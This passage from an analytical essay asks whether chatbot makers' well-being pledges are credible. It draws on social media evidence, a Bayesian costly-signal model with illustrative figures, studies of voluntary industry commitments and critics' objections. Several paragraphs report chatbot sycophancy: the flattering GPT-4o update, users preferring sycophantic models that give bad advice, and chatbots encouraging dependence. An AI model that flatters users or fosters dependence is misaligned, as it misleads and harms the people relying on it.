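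The two results differ largely because they concern different questions. The first is more relevant to whether screens in general make children miserable, and the second to whether Instagram does so for a girl who spends her evenings on it. Both are correlations, so neither shows that the apps caused the unhappiness. A correlation of 0.2 also doesn't mean that banning Instagram would remove 4% of anyone's distress. JCOTS calls the independent evidence on mental health unsettled.

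Experiments can separate cause from effect, but the large one on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election covered adults and found small average effects. Teenagers might react more strongly, and a teenager who gives up Instagram while her friends stay on it may feel left out. Haidt argues that platforms harm whole groups of friends in ways that an experiment on individuals can't detect. He could be right, but his claim is harder to refute if those experiments can't test it. A better test would take entire schools off the apps for a term and compare them with similar schools.

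The dispute over the size of the average harm matters less for predicting companies' behavior than for judging the damage. Meta's documents can show whether it accepted a loss of usage for a safer design, even if the average harm was small. But if the harm was small, some refusals look more reasonable, because a chief executive who rejects a change that would reduce usage and bring only a tiny benefit hasn't necessarily broken a pledge.

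### What a pledge says about a company

A pledge is substantive if the company would accept a real loss of usage to keep it, and for show if it wouldn't. The platform record can suggest how likely a pledge is to be substantive before anyone looks at a particular company. Bayes' rule then gives the effect of new evidence:

$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(N \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid N)}$$

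Here $S$ means the company's pledge is or would be substantive, $N$ means it is for show, and $E$ is the new evidence. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how often the two kinds of company would produce that evidence.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that 30% of chatbot makers are sincere. Almost every company publishes a pledge, including 95% of the sincere ones and 90% of the others, because a blog post takes almost no effort and parents like to read it. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.06, so a pledge raises the chance that a company is sincere from 30% to 31%.

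The company then has to decide whether to do something that would reduce usage. Before that decision, the chance that its pledge is substantive is 31%. The last column of the table shows the chance after each possible outcome.

| What the company does | Likelihood if substantive | Likelihood if for show | Chance that the pledge is substantive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a visible loss of usage, with no outside pressure | 40% | 5% | 78% |
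| Accepts the same loss while facing lawsuits | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Accepts no visible loss, with no outside pressure | 60% | 95% | 22% |

The first row describes a costly signal, an idea the economist Michael Spence made famous in 1973 with the example of education. Employers can use education to identify able people if studying is harder for the less able. A signal works only if a sincere sender loses less by sending it than an insincere one. Two companies that each give up 2% of their daily users lose the same revenue, but the sincere one also gets something it wanted, healthier users, so it is more willing to accept the loss.

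Outsiders can learn little about a company's sincerity from a loss of usage that any company would have accepted. In Psychiatric Times' *A Not So Happy Third Birthday for ChatGPT* (2025), the psychiatrist Allen Frances and a co-author suspect that reforms promised under pressure from lawsuits and the press may be "more performative than real". The second row shows why that suspicion is reasonable but proves little, since sincere companies also act under pressure. Character.AI lost real usage when it banned open-ended chat for minors, but it did so amid several lawsuits and a new law, so the ban should only slightly increase an outsider's confidence in the company's sincerity.

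To be a strong signal, a loss must also be one that the company expected and did not reverse. OpenAI's switch to the less flattering GPT-5 counts in its favor, but the company may not have foreseen the backlash, and it soon partly reversed the change. Facebook's 50 million lost hours are also a weak signal, because they came mostly from videos that earned little.

Years without a visible sacrifice, the third row, give outsiders only weak evidence about a company's sincerity, because a sincere company may rarely have to choose between users' well-being and usage, or may never publicize the choice. OpenAI and Anthropic could make their sacrifices visible by publishing an A/B test in which they rejected the more popular version, along with how much usage they gave up.

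The starting figure also matters. Someone who had read only the leaked Meta documents might start at 10% instead of 30%. After the pledge and an unforced loss of usage, that person would reach about 48%, while someone who started at 30% would reach 78%. So a biased selection of platform cases can still affect the answer after good evidence about a chatbot maker arrives.

A company can also make its pledge more informative, for example by promising not to release any model above a published sycophancy score and letting an outside auditor check. If half of sincere companies but only a fifth of the others would sign such a promise, the signature alone would raise the chance that a company is sincere from 30% to 52%. That is a much larger increase than a blog post produces, because a company that expects to break the promise has something to lose by making it.

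### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

There is also evidence from older industries that doesn't depend on leaked information. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a code of good practice called Responsible Care. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than companies that hadn't joined. The program then had no effective penalties, so a polluting company could join for its reputation and change very little.

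The same program did better at reducing accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated that members had about three fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants. Companies had more reason to prevent accidents than to cut pollution, because an explosion wrecks their own plant, whereas the neighbors breathe most of the pollution. Similarly, a model that deletes a customer's files hurts the chatbot maker's business at once, but one that encourages dependence may not.

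In 2023, fifteen AI companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust that the White House had negotiated, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company tests its models with outside experts. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

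| Company | Share of the 30 indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon and Meta | 67% each |
| Average of all 16 | 53% |
| Apple | 13% |

Wang and colleagues used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, so a zero means that they did not find enough public evidence. The company may still have done the work. This affects security most, since a company has good reason not to describe how it protects its models from theft. Public reporting was the only area in which the companies had promised to publish anything. Apple also had only five months between signing and the cut-off.

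Some high scores mean equally little. The average for marking AI-generated images and sound was 92%, partly because companies that made neither got full credit. A company could also earn the point for protecting children by taking any constructive step. Meta earned it for working with two child-protection organizations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child sexual exploitation.

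The individual indicators are more useful for predicting well-being pledges than the totals. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. A well-being pledge depends heavily on whether somebody can block a launch, but only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the highest totals, got no point for this. That result may be out of date, since OpenAI promised in May 2025 to block releases on the basis of human judgment.

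The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. A company that would have tested its models with outside experts anyway gets the same point as one that started because of its promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilling them and require companies to report publicly. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists what it has done on each of its commitments. None of the eight commitments involved accepting less use of a company's product, so high scores are weak evidence that companies would keep a promise that did.

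### Arguments that the comparison misleads

Some critics think chatbots may have the opposite effect from social media, at least on politics. In a March 2026 Financial Times article, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch tested popular chatbots on questions about policy and society. He found that all of them nudge people away from extreme positions. James Rosen-Birch objected in UnHerd (2026) that the "people" were language models playing users. He also argued that the research Burn-Murdoch cited didn't justify the fixed weights he had used to combine each user's first opinion (80%) with the chatbot's reply (20%).

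Rosen-Birch's criticism is strong, because a simulated user can't show how far a real one would move, but it doesn't establish that chatbots polarize people. A fair test would ask real people for their opinions before and after a month of ordinary use. It would include people who share their views freely, since a sycophantic chatbot may agree with them. Even if Burn-Murdoch is right that chatbots moderate people's politics, they can still keep people up late at night.

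Hinduja's objection is narrower and harder to dismiss. He accepts that companion apps, which simulate a relationship, need strict rules, but he thinks a ban written with social media in mind would deprive students of a useful tool. JCOTS replies that lawmakers can't usefully separate companions from general-purpose chatbots, because any chatbot that can hold an emotional conversation can cause the same harms. The two positions are closer than they seem, since Hinduja also wants the law to cover what a system does deep in a conversation, whatever its label. It makes sense to judge pledges by the same standard, because a company can keep a promise about its companion characters while someone comes to treat its homework helper as their closest friend.

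Other critics fear that the comparison is too reassuring. ARI's *Introducing a Non-Personified Chatbot Default Setting as a Safety Guardrail for Minors* argues that the approach taken to social media is insufficient because people attribute human qualities such as empathy to a chatbot that imitates conversation. The proposed default would make the chatbot seem less like a person, which a time limit cannot do. Like Hinduja's objection, this one is mainly about which safeguards work. Companies that resisted private accounts to protect growth might resist a less humanlike chatbot for the same reason.

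*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, rejects much of the comparison. Ambrose argues that research doesn't support calling social media or chatbots addictive or likening their harm to that of cigarettes, and that chatbots differ too much from one another for blanket rules. The first point is fair with regard to health, since many measured effects are small. But a company can face a choice between usage and well-being even if its product isn't addictive.

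Ambrose also calls sycophancy a scapegoat and cites Anthropic's finding that only 9% of its chatbot's answers are sycophantic. But that figure is an average across personal guidance, and the rate was much higher for guidance about relationships. Ambrose cites a study in Science that works against the report's conclusion. Users in the study preferred sycophantic models even when the models gave bad advice, which Ambrose takes as a reason to leave the feature alone. Adults may want a kinder chatbot, and a company can respect that. But the same preference probably helped the flattering GPT-4o update pass its A/B test, so relying on what users like is risky.
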